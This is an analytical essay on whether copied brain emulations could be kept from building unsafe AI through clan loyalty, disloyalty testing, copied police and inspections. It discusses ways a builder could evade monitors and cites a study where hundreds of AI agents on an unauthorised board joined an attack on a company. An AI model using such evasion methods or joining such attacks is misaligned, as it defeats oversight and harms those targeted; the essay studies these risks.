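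The worry about too much conformity is harder to dismiss. An overcautious society might put off a safe AI for years, and the delay could be fatal if others kept attempting unsafe builds in the meantime. An unsafe AI would be just as permanent if somebody else built it, so irreversibility doesn't settle whether an emulation should act on her own judgement. If she is careful and has good evidence, she may be right to act when nobody can restrain the other builders. But the case for acting alone is very weak if they can be restrained, since she could wait, improve the design and let others check it.

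The principle could also keep insiders from acting against a dangerous project. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. A vote among those with access would probably have kept the papers secret. An emulated employee who thinks her employer is secretly building an unsafe AI could likewise be outvoted by coworkers who all approve of the project. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders. It clearly should when an AI might harm everyone.

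In the model, someone who blocks a good project alone makes the same kind of mistake as someone who starts a bad one alone, so the employee should also doubt her own judgement. But her mistake would do much less harm. If she reports a project that turns out to be safe, her employer loses some time and probably some money. She can also tell inspectors that the project exists without publishing how to build the AI.

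## Would loyalty to a copy clan stop a would-be builder?

An emulation who wants to build an unsafe AI might be stopped by other copies of the same person. They know how she thinks, and her crimes would damage their reputation too. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour clans whose members are loyal enough to die for their shared aims. If he is right, a clan of a million might amount to one potential builder instead of a million. But the same loyalty would make the clan far more dangerous if it decided to build.

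### Why competition might favour loyal copies

Shulman thinks short-lived copies of an emulation, made when she is at her most productive, could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. But an employer would have to delete enormous numbers of these copies, and any copy who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape.

Breeding better workers from the most successful copies would also require deleting copies to free hardware for the next generation. The gains from breeding would build up over time, whereas working at peak performance raises output only once.

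When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one group outbid the others for it. Emulations who refused deletion would be less productive and eventually couldn't pay for the hardware they run on. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to make up most of the population in an unregulated market. A country could ban them, but its economy might soon fall far behind that of a country that allowed them. He thinks only a singleton, meaning one power able to control this competition everywhere, could reliably prevent this.

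Some people might not think of deletion as death. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Others might see deletion as death but accept dying for a cause, as some soldiers do. Even if such people were rare, copies of them could fill the economy.

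An emulation might be happy to be deleted after an hour's work and still disobey her clan because she was convinced that her AI design would save everyone. Sharing the clan's aims wouldn't stop her, because the unilateralist's curse arises even among agents who want the same thing. For loyalty to stop her, she would also have to defer to the clan when she thought it was mistaken. One reader of a reply to Shulman similarly argued that a superorganism needs members who put its needs, "as expressed by this particular command hierarchy", above their own lives.

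### How a clan would keep its members loyal

Every copy started from one saved state begins with the same motives, so a clan can learn about all of them by testing a few. Shulman suggests psychological tests, direct inspection of the running software and staged situations. Examiners might give a copy a promising AI design and access to what looks like an unguarded data centre, then see whether she reports them or starts building. They could repeat the test on the next copy, who would have no memory of it.

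Finding very rare disloyalty takes many tests. If a thousand copies all pass, the examiners can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% would fail. In a clan of a million, that still allows for up to about 3,000 disloyal members. To lower that limit to one in a million, the examiners would need about three million tests without a failure. At an hour each, those tests would take about 340 years of experienced time, but a clan of a million could complete them in three hours.

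These figures depend on the staged temptation being as strong as a real one. It would be hard to fake a design good enough to convince an expert that she had solved AI safety. Examiners who test nearly identical copies in the same situation also learn little about what those copies would do in a different one.

Even a copy who passes may change later. Shulman proposes that members agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state. This would work well against gradual change. Suppose each member's values drift in small random steps, and becoming a builder takes a change three times the standard deviation of a year's drift. About 1,350 members out of a million would have drifted that far by the end of the year. If the clan replaced everyone monthly, the same change would be more than ten times the standard deviation of a month's drift, and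 practically nobody would reach it.

Replacing members is less effective against sudden changes of mind. If one member in a million is converted by an argument each month, a clan of a million gains one convert a month, however often it replaces people. With daily replacement, each convert has less than a day to act before someone without the new belief takes her place. But she could leave notes for her successor, who would probably find the same argument persuasive.

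Resetting copies to the saved state also restores any mistakes in it. If the saved version of a researcher wrongly trusts some safety test, every replacement will too. Somebody has to decide when to update the saved state, and a builder who secretly substituted her own file would soon have a million helpers.

### From a million decisions to one

Loyalty could reduce the risk from honest mistakes even if members disagreed about an AI design, because the optimists would obey the clan instead of building. For example, suppose there are a thousand clans of a million copies each, with the same correlation of 0.9 between members' errors as before. Suppose also that the unsafe build is four standard deviations below zero, so that about one informed judge in 32,000 wrongly approves it.

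| Who decides in each clan | Chance that somebody builds |
|---|---|
| Any member can decide alone | 99% |
| The clan decides by pooling its members' judgements, but one member in 10,000 disobeys | 34% |
| One leader decides and everybody obeys | 3% |
| The clan decides by pooling its members' judgements, and everybody obeys | 1% |

Pooling works slightly better than following a leader because it averages out the errors that members don't share. The larger benefit comes from obedience, but even one disobedient member in 10,000 would raise the risk from 1% to 34%, because there would be 100,000 such members across all the clans. Mass testing and frequent replacement would therefore have to work extremely well.

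### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that nature and human history give little reason to expect loyalty on this scale. Values are better integrated within one brain than across a species, and within a team than across a nation. Parts of a large system may develop different values as they adapt to different conditions, and finding and correcting those differences could take a lot of effort. Even people who share the same values can coordinate badly.

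He also thinks frequent replacement would greatly reduce a clan's ability to innovate. Copies who learn different jobs become different people, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that keeps returning to a single version must either throw that learning away or use a generalist who is worse at each job than a specialist. He adds that evolution has already made humans fairly good at working in loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further might make minds less agile.

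Hanson expects property, contracts and trade to provide most of the economic benefits that Shulman attributes to loyalty. An emulation could agree before her creation to start with certain resources and to end when she could no longer pay for hardware. Clans would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from one another, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would take little extra effort.

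He allows that all the workers in one occupation might be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and that they would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. But he sees no reason for this to produce loyalty on a much larger scale. A clan might then contain many small loyal groups instead of one superorganism.

If Hanson is right, loyalty may not protect society against lone builders. A contract can get a copy to accept deletion without giving her any reason to follow the clan's judgement about AI. It could forbid her to build, but somebody would have to detect the breach in time to stop her. Shulman's argument also doesn't show that loyalty would keep copies from building unsafe AI, because competition rewards those who work hard and accept deletion, but might not reward those who turn down a profitable but dangerous project.

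Hanson later added that societies would be wary of clans that favoured their own members. He argues that modern economies weakened family clans because people needed to move between jobs and deal fairly with strangers. Copies would have even stronger reasons than relatives to help one another, so firms and cities of emulations would watch for nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. Clans would then have less power over their members, but a builder would also be more likely to work beside people from other clans, who would have less reason to protect her.

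### When would a clan report one of its own?

Members of a clan would naturally share a reputation, because an employer who catches one copy stealing learns something about all the others. If one crime led employers to cut the pay of a million copies by 1%, the clan would lose the equivalent of 10,000 members' pay. When wages barely cover hardware costs, a clan might not survive such a cut.

Governments might also punish whole clans. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* predicts collective punishment in a world of human clones, because witnesses and cheap DNA tests couldn't tell clan members apart. Copies of an emulation might look just as alike to a witness. A clan that shared the penalty would have a reason to discourage would-be builders, and it could threaten to expel them. Expulsion might be a serious threat, since the notes suggest that a clan would learn a lot about its members' particular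 weaknesses, and that an expelled member would lose access to most of this knowledge.

Once a member has started building, though, the others may do better to hide her. Suppose the authorities impose a penalty F on the whole clan if they discover the project themselves. If members keep quiet, the chance of discovery is d. If they report the project, the clan pays only a fraction g of the penalty, but it also suffers a cost S that the authorities can't waive, such as lost business. Members who care only about the clan's costs should report when

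S + gF < dF

Suppose the penalty F is 100 and d is 20%, so silence costs the clan 20 on average. If a clan that reports still pays half the penalty, reporting costs at least 50, and members should keep quiet. If it pays only a tenth, they should report as long as the lost business costs less than 10.

A larger penalty makes reporting more attractive if g, the share of the penalty a clan still faces after reporting, is smaller than d, the chance that a hidden project is discovered. If g is larger than d, a larger penalty makes hiding more attractive. A government that wants clans to report should therefore forgive most of the penalty for those that do. If members' help in hiding a project cut the chance of discovery to 5%, the government would have to forgive more than 95%. But a clan that expected complete forgiveness would have less reason to prevent projects in the first place, so the government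 should probably offer the most forgiveness to clans that report early.

A clan member who thought the AI might kill everyone would have a much stronger reason to report it than any penalty could provide. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they might not see the danger. Nobody could punish a clan after an AI had destroyed civilisation. The penalty could also punish the wrong people if thieves had stolen a copy and tricked her into building the AI, unless the clan could prove the theft.

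A clan's disapproval might not depend on how harmful an act is. Cato Unbound's *A Follow-Up Comment* (2014) gives the hypothetical example of a man who works on the Sabbath and assaults somebody. In a society governed by clans, both acts shame his clan, whereas a modern state treats them very differently. By the same reasoning, a clan might punish a member for harmless but embarrassing research and admire one who took a dangerous risk with AI.

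Competition could also favour clans that are good at hiding things. In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson warns that when enforcement is weak, a competitive world selects for cheats who only appear successful. He therefore expects emulations to care more about good law.

### What twins and relatives do

There are no emulations to study, so the nearest evidence comes from identical twins. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged about 11 to 83, play a prisoner's dilemma game. In such games, each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both exploit. The identical twins cooperated more than the fraternal twins, as *Social development of twins* also reports.

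This gives Shulman some support, but a game is a weak test of whether someone would give up an ambition or their life. Twins also cooperate for reasons besides shared genes, and Segal and Hershberger examined whether social closeness was one of them. Copies who had spent decades in different jobs might no longer feel close.

The result may also be a warning, because in the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means refusing to inform on an accomplice. If identical twins are better at cooperating in this sense, copies might be especially reluctant to report each other.

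Studies of terrorists who acted alone have found that people close to them often knew of the plan. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, examined 119 people who had carried out or planned such attacks. In 64% of cases, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58% somebody else knew details of the preparations. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 cases, most of them from the same dataset, and found that attackers were generally poor at keeping secrets and usually gave themselves away months or even years in advance. But they chose cases with plenty of information about the preparations, which probably favoured attackers who had talked.

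An FBI study found that other people knew of attackers' plans much less often. According to HSToday, somebody knew about the planning or preparation in only a quarter of the 52 cases. Everyone in that study had carried out an attack, so it would have missed plots that failed because somebody reported them. But some attackers do tell nobody. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* says that the few people who knew Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people in Pittsburgh in 2018, had no idea what he was planning.

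Who hears about a plan can depend on the attacker's beliefs. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, found that 46% of the lone attackers it studied had revealed their extreme views or intentions to someone. Religiously inspired attackers made 45% of their disclosures to friends and family, but right-wing attackers made only 18% of theirs to these groups. An emulation who expected her clan to object might likewise hide her plans from it and tell strangers who shared her enthusiasm.

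People who know about a plan don't always report it. Bystanders had seen warning signs in 18 of 20 attacks summarized by PoliceOne, but they had not always come forward. Family and close friends are in the best position to notice, but they often resist telling the police. Community leaders and company employees are more likely to report something, but they see less. Fellow copies would be much like family, while colleagues from other clans would be more like company employees. A workplace with both might therefore be safer than one run by a single clan.

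Even honest reports could be hard to use. *The Base Rate Study* surveyed 2,108 members of the general population, and 7.8% said they had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. If the same share of a billion emulations had seen somebody threaten to build an unsafe AI, they could make 78 million reports, nearly all of them about people who would never try.

An emulation would also have less need to confide in anyone who might report her, since any copies she made after deciding to build would already agree with her. If a project needed a hundred recruits, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that they would all keep quiet would be 0.6%. If they were identical copies who all made the same choice, the chance would be 95%.

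### When the clan decides to build

Loyalty makes a member less likely to build an unsafe AI alone, but it makes a clan much more capable of building one if the clan wants to. Members who think the design is unsafe would still work on it, keep it secret and accept deletion before an inspector could question them. As a loose analogy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents on an unauthorised message board joined an attack on another company.

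Whether loyalty lowers the overall risk depends partly on how capable a lone builder would be. In the earlier example, with a build at four standard deviations below zero, about 32,000 of a billion copies wrongly approve it on average. If each were free to act and had a one in a million chance of success, the risk would be about 3%. With perfect loyalty and pooled judgement, the chance that some clan decides to build is about 1%. Assuming such a clan always succeeds, loyalty reduces the risk only if a lone builder's chance of success is more than about one in 2.5 million. If only a large team could build unsafe AI, loyalty would mostly help the builders.

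Loyal clans might also take larger risks. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Self-concerned people would be horrified by that loss, whereas a superorganism might see it as routine deletions and replace its members afterwards. A superorganism should still fear building an unsafe AI, because one that also destroyed its backups would be a disaster even for it. But it might be too willing to gamble if it believed some backups would survive.

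A clan member who objected might find it hard to leave. In an essay for Cato Unbound, the legal historian Mark Weiner compares criminal gangs and mafias to traditional clans because both have strong solidarity, give members little chance to leave and tend to feud. A clan that controlled its members' hardware and saved states could make leaving harder still. An objector would probably achieve little if the clan could replace her with a copy saved before her doubts began.

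Loyalty within clans also does nothing to stop a rival clan from building. It could even make a race worse. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, teams take less care the more they mind losing to someone else. Econlib's *Kling on Clans* (2013) summarises Weiner's view that under clan rule, feuds break the peace and people can't rely on contracts with strangers. Weiner thinks only a strong central state can replace clan rule, though the Econlib post expresses doubt about this. Shulman suggests that superorganisms could enforce treaties against dangerous technology through joint inspection teams of loyal copies from each side.

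## Could emulated minds watch one another well enough?

Some clans would hide a member who was building an unsafe AI, and a clan that had decided to build one would hide the whole project. To prevent this, a society would need inspectors from outside the clan. Human inspectors could never check a billion minds, but emulated inspectors might, because a government could copy them as easily as anyone else copied workers.

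### Police who can be copied

Shulman imagines a police force made up of copies of one officer, kept loyal by the same testing and frequent replacement that a clan would use. The force might have one officer for every other resident. It could stop people from developing dangerous weapons, limit experiments on emulated brains or protect a democratic constitution.

Copied inspectors could also help rival governments trust each other. In Shulman's scheme, each government contributes copies of its own officers to a joint team, which runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. The whole team sees the same information, and any member can alert the rest of the world to a violation. Members can send only short, public messages, which leave little room for codes. The team regularly returns to a saved state, so inspectors forget whatever military secrets they have seen. Human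 inspectors would remember those secrets, which is one reason governments dislike letting them in. But each side would still have to trust that the computer was running the program as written.

In *Rules*, Hanson describes a police copy that protects privacy in a similar way. An isolated copy of an officer reads someone's private files in as much detail as it likes. If it finds no crime, it reports only that and then ends. If the files hold a design for a powerful AI, the copy's knowledge of the design is lost too, so inspections needn't spread dangerous methods. But the protection depends on who chooses the question. A government could use the same kind of copy to find out whether somebody supports the opposition, and a one-word answer would be enough to arrest them.

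*Rules* also suggests that courts could read minds at a shallow level to detect lies and intentions. They could also question an archived copy of a suspect, saved just before a particular moment, to learn what she knew then. These methods would work best against malice. A builder who sincerely believes her AI is safe has no guilty intention to detect, and a copy of her from last week would also say that the AI is safe. The police would do better to enforce a ban on every unapproved build, since an officer can recognise a secret project without judging whether the AI is safe.

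### How few attempts could get through

Suppose a billion builders attempt ten unsafe builds a year in total, the illustrative rate used earlier, and the police stop 99% of them. The formula for honest mistakes also applies here, with attempts in place of judges. It gives a chance of about 10% a year, and 63% over a decade, that at least one attempt succeeds. Over a century, a successful unsafe build is practically certain. To keep the risk over a century to 1%, the police could miss only about one attempt in 100,000.

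That is a very high standard. Bostrom notes that even well-run states don't prevent every murder, though they try hard to. Policing would be easier if surveillance also discouraged people from trying. If it cut attempts from ten a year to one, the police could miss one in 10,000. Greedy builders would probably be the easiest to deter. Punishment would do little to stop someone bent on destruction, or someone convinced that her AI would save everyone.

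### Learning from attempts that fail

The formula treats the police as if they never learned anything. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper about how AI developers could justify deploying their systems, criticises a very similar calculation for this reason. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, point out that a developer who catches one AI system trying to cause a catastrophe would look much harder at all the others. In their simplest example, the developer withdraws every system after the first clear attempt, until it has shown again that they are safe. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent, the chance of that is

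P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If the police caught 99% of attempts to build an unsafe AI, and the first one they caught led to a shutdown that prevented any more, the total risk would be 1%, however many people wanted to try. A society couldn't switch off a billion residents after one arrest, but it might suspend AI research while it improved its defences. Even a modest response would help a great deal. If the police started with a 1% miss rate and cut it by a tenth after every attempt they caught, the chance that any attempt ever succeeded would be about 10%.

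Secrecy takes away much of this benefit. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, the police catch 9%, and the other 90% fail unnoticed because the AI doesn't work. Then there is a 10% chance that a success comes before the first arrest. Unnoticed failures also teach builders what to do differently, so Clymer and colleagues suggest letting AI systems practise before measuring how often they get past security. Police could similarly ask copies of expert builders to hide harmless projects and let them remember each failure. If a clan quietly dealt with its own offender, everyone else would miss the warning.

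There may also be no time to learn. Clymer and colleagues worry about many AI systems acting at once, before developers can react. A clan whose members shared a mistaken belief might start a hundred builds on the same day. Even if the police had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Builders could also act faster than governments. If a government took a week to change its rules, builders running at a thousand times human speed would have about 19 subjective years to exploit the old ones.

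### What it would cost

If every resident had a personal officer who ran at the same speed, half of all minds would be police. Each worker would need a second set of hardware, in an economy where most workers can barely pay for their own. Police would be 9% of all minds with one officer for every ten residents, and they would be 1% with one for every hundred.

A government could save money by closely watching only the clans with AI research skills. If 1% of emulations were AI researchers, giving each of them an officer would take about 1% of all minds. But copies of anyone else, run at high speed, could learn AI research within days, so the government would also have to notice who was studying it.

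Random visits would take fewer police than constant watching. Suppose each visit takes an hour and always reveals any project under way. If a project receives k visits on average, the chance that it receives none is e^−k. For the police to miss only one project in 100,000, k must be about 11.5. The table shows the share of all running minds that would have to be police if every visit reveals the project, and if only one in ten does. Project length is in experienced time, and officers run at the same speed as residents.

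| Length of the project | Every visit reveals it | One visit in ten reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 32% | 83% |
| One week | 6.4% | 41% |
| One month | 1.6% | 14% |
| One year | 0.13% | 1.3% |

Long projects would therefore take little monitoring to catch, and original research on a new kind of AI would probably take years of experienced time. Short projects would take much more monitoring. Someone who stole a finished design might need only a day or two of computing, and catching them with random visits would take nearly as much monitoring as watching constantly.

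These figures assume that one visit's failure doesn't make the next more likely to fail. That assumption would probably be badly wrong for identical officers, because a trick that fooled one would fool the rest. The police would need officers from several clans, or at least officers with very different training.

False alarms would be another drawback. A billion emulations running at human speed and visited weekly would receive 52 billion visits a year. If one visit in a million wrongly raised an alarm, there would be 52,000 false alarms a year, or about 5,200 for each of the ten real attempts. Bostrom imagines that if attackers had already destroyed several cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing thousands for every plotter would be much harder to accept. Hanson's police copy would be most useful for a second, more thorough inspection,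 which could clear most of the innocent without telling anyone what was in their files.

### Can the police keep up with a growing population?

The number of police could grow as fast as the rest of the population, since copying a trained officer takes no longer than copying a trained programmer. But keeping police at a fixed share of the population wouldn't be enough. A larger population would make more attempts to build an unsafe AI, so the police would have to miss a smaller fraction of them to keep the risk from rising.

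With random visits, a thousandfold increase in population, from a million builders to a billion, multiplies the number of visits each resident receives by only two and a half. At the same rate of attempts per person, a million builders would make one attempt a century, and the police could miss 1% of attempts without exceeding a 1% risk. That takes an average of 4.6 visits per project. A billion builders require 11.5 visits per project, and a trillion require 18.4.

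The result is much worse if there are hiding methods that no officer can recognise. Suppose one attempt in a thousand uses such a method. A billion builders would make a thousand attempts in a century, so one would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success would be 63%. More police visits wouldn't help, and doubling the population would double the average number of successes.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, expect that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers will benefit at first and defenders later. One of their models concerns software flaws that attackers can use only if defenders haven't found them, but it applies equally well to ways of hiding an AI project. Suppose there are 100 such ways, and builders and inspectors each discover some at random. If each side finds 10, builders will know nine that inspectors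 don't, on average. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to nine, and it reaches zero once inspectors know all 100.

Defenders can win in this way only if they can cover every possible point of attack and reliably defend any point they cover fully. To adapt an example from Garfinkel and Dafoe, a wall along half a border is far less than half as useful as a complete one. Their model also assumes that no new flaws appear. An economy that doubled every few weeks would keep producing new machines and software, which would create new places to hide, so inspectors might never finish covering everything even if their numbers grew as fast as the builders'.

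In the same model, defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. This suggests using copies of a suspect as inspectors, since they would think of the same hiding places. The copies might also sympathise with her, but an inspection team could pair them with officers from a rival clan.

### Where a builder could hide

Inspectors can visit only the computers they know about. A government could register every processor as it leaves the factory, much as Bostrom suggests tracking key materials and equipment in biotechnology. Someone might still salvage processors from scrapped machines or build a secret factory. If better methods let someone build an unsafe AI with only the hardware needed to run one emulation, the register would have to track nearly every machine. It might also have to cover computers in space, and Shulman suggests that a world authority may be impossible to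 create once emulations have dispersed there.

Encryption could also hide what emulations are doing. Bostrom argues that police who could see everyone's hands and screens wouldn't need to break codes. But an emulation doesn't need a physical screen, and its work may never leave the computer. Inspectors would need access to the running software, which they could read once the computer had decrypted it, just as a thief could. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted, but they are very slow. If they became fast, inspectors might be able to tell that a machine was busy but not what it was doing.

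Inspectors could sometimes check a machine without understanding its contents, because software can repeat its calculations exactly. They could take two snapshots of an emulation an hour apart, run the first forward with the same inputs and see whether the result matched the second. A mismatch would suggest that the machine had done something else in between. Checking 1% of all hours this way would take about 1% as much computing as the emulations used. The check would catch an emulation that had paused its life to train an AI, but not one that was designing an AI in its head.

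Fast suspects could also hide evidence from slow inspectors. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, an hour's visit by a human-speed inspector would feel like six weeks. Inspectors could run faster too, and if cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson estimates, a fast visit would use the same amount of computing as a slow one. They could also take a snapshot before the suspect could hide anything and study it later. But if studying the snapshot took a day, the suspect might finish the AI before anyone read the report.

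Governments that refused to cooperate could undo this work. With ten attempts a year worldwide, a country that contained 1% of builders and didn't inspect them would let through an average of one attempt per decade. Even if every other country caught everyone, there would be a 63% chance of at least one attempt going ahead each decade. The risk could be higher, since builders elsewhere could move there. Bostrom argues that if one malicious act could kill billions, the world couldn't let any state refuse to watch its citizens, even a well-governed one trying to protect their privacy.

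Some officers might become builders. They would see other people's research, know how inspections worked and have access to a lot of hardware. Under Shulman's scheme, a disloyal officer would have to fool teammates from another clan, each with a separate way to raise the alarm. That seems a good defence against one officer who changes her mind. It would do less against a flaw in the saved state, because every officer from that clan would have it. Hanson warns in *Rules* that clans may form even more effective coalitions than families do, so legal decisions would need stronger safeguards against their influence.

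### Bostrom's surveillance proposal

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" describes what such a system might look like for humans. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a deliberately Orwellian name, with cameras and microphones that upload video and audio continuously. AI software flags suspicious activity to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, watching everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP and could pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

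Emulations wouldn't need tags, since their hardware already records everything they do. Weekly one-hour visits would occupy about 0.6% of all running minds, roughly the share of output that Bostrom had in mind. The effort would be very different, though, because his officers would look only at people the software had flagged, while the police copies would visit everybody.

Bostrom thinks that a reliable system would take many years to build, but that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to switch it on. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". The argument for building early is stronger for emulations, because their population grows from a thousand to a billion in about 60 weeks in the earlier example. A government that waited for the first serious attempt might not have time to design a police force, let alone agree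 on a treaty.

He also suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent groups to each approve a search and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. Under another, the system would send anonymous footage to a hundred random citizens and pass it to the authorities if at least ten thought it suspicious. Police copies would suit such rules well, since they can forget everything except the answer.

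In his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that governments would be very reluctant to give these powers back. He criticises Bostrom for offering no plan for getting a world authority to use its power wisely and then reliably step down. One commenter replied that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in a narrow case, where a single malicious act could kill billions. This reply is fair to Bostrom, who says explicitly that he hasn't judged whether surveillance would be good overall, but it doesn't address the practical problem of getting governments to give up the powers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too much on governance.

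Emulations would make Tabarrok's worry more serious in one respect, because a government with an emulation of one obedient officer could staff every post with copies of her. A human police state needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may get tired or refuse to shoot protesters.

### One world power as enforcer

Shulman suggests that clans could gradually extend joint inspection until it covered the whole world, which would create a singleton. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in principle do the same by force.

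A singleton would largely remove the unilateralist's curse, because only one body could approve a powerful AI. With no rivals to beat, it could also wait for better evidence. But nobody could stop it if it approved an unsafe AI, and Bostrom calls such a government a potential single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology took control of it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

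Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more (Econlib, 2008, quoting his own chapter on the subject). He thinks people who want a world government to handle global risks could easily bring about something worse. His figure isn't based on emulations, and a world that already had a universal police force would presumably be at greater risk.

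Caplan's account of why dictatorships end is more useful here than the 5%. In 2005 he wrote at Econlib that succession is the key to how long they last. A totalitarian state has to keep finding new leaders who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, the state will fall behind unless it lets potential leaders learn from them, but what they learn can destroy their faith in the system. He concludes that the greatest dangers are political movement towards world government and technology that solves the problem of succession.

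An emulated dictator wouldn't die of old age. If she became inflexible or began to have doubts, her officials could restore her from a saved state, and they could do the same to the police and to themselves. Copies of the dictator might fight over who should rule, but a law giving power to the newest copy could prevent that. Universal inspection might also require a world government. With no foreign countries left, dissidents would have nowhere to go and no example of a better life.

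Bostrom thinks some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in exchange for protection from mass destruction. A careful system built in calm times could lower that risk if it prevented a harsher one from being built in a panic. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends heavily on how often someone would attempt an unsafe build, which nobody knows. At ten attempts a year, a society without police would probably be destroyed before dictatorship became a concern. If there were only one attempt every thousand years, the chance of an unsafe build over a century would be about 10% with no police at all, and a permanent police force might be the larger danger.

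### What inspection does to people

Even a well-run monitoring system would do harm. Bostrom expects people who know they are always on the record to become more guarded and conventional. Emulations might become that way even in their thoughts. Someone studying how an AI could escape control would look much like someone building an AI that could, so careful researchers might avoid the subject, which would be bad for AI safety.

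Questioning an archived copy raises a harder problem. She may remember only an ordinary working day, and she hasn't yet done whatever the police suspect. If investigators delete her after the interview, the copy who answered their questions is dead, even though her later self is still alive. They could also restart her hundreds of times with different threats and keep only the version that confessed. Courts could refuse such evidence, but only if they knew about the other interviews.

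The police copies matter too. If each officer made only one visit, checking on a billion residents weekly would mean starting and ending 52 billion officers a year. A government could limit recruitment to people who sincerely saw such an ending as forgetting, not dying. If they were wrong, the police force would kill more people every two and a half years than the roughly 117 billion humans who have ever lived. Longer-lived officers would reduce the number of endings, but they would remember more of what they had read.
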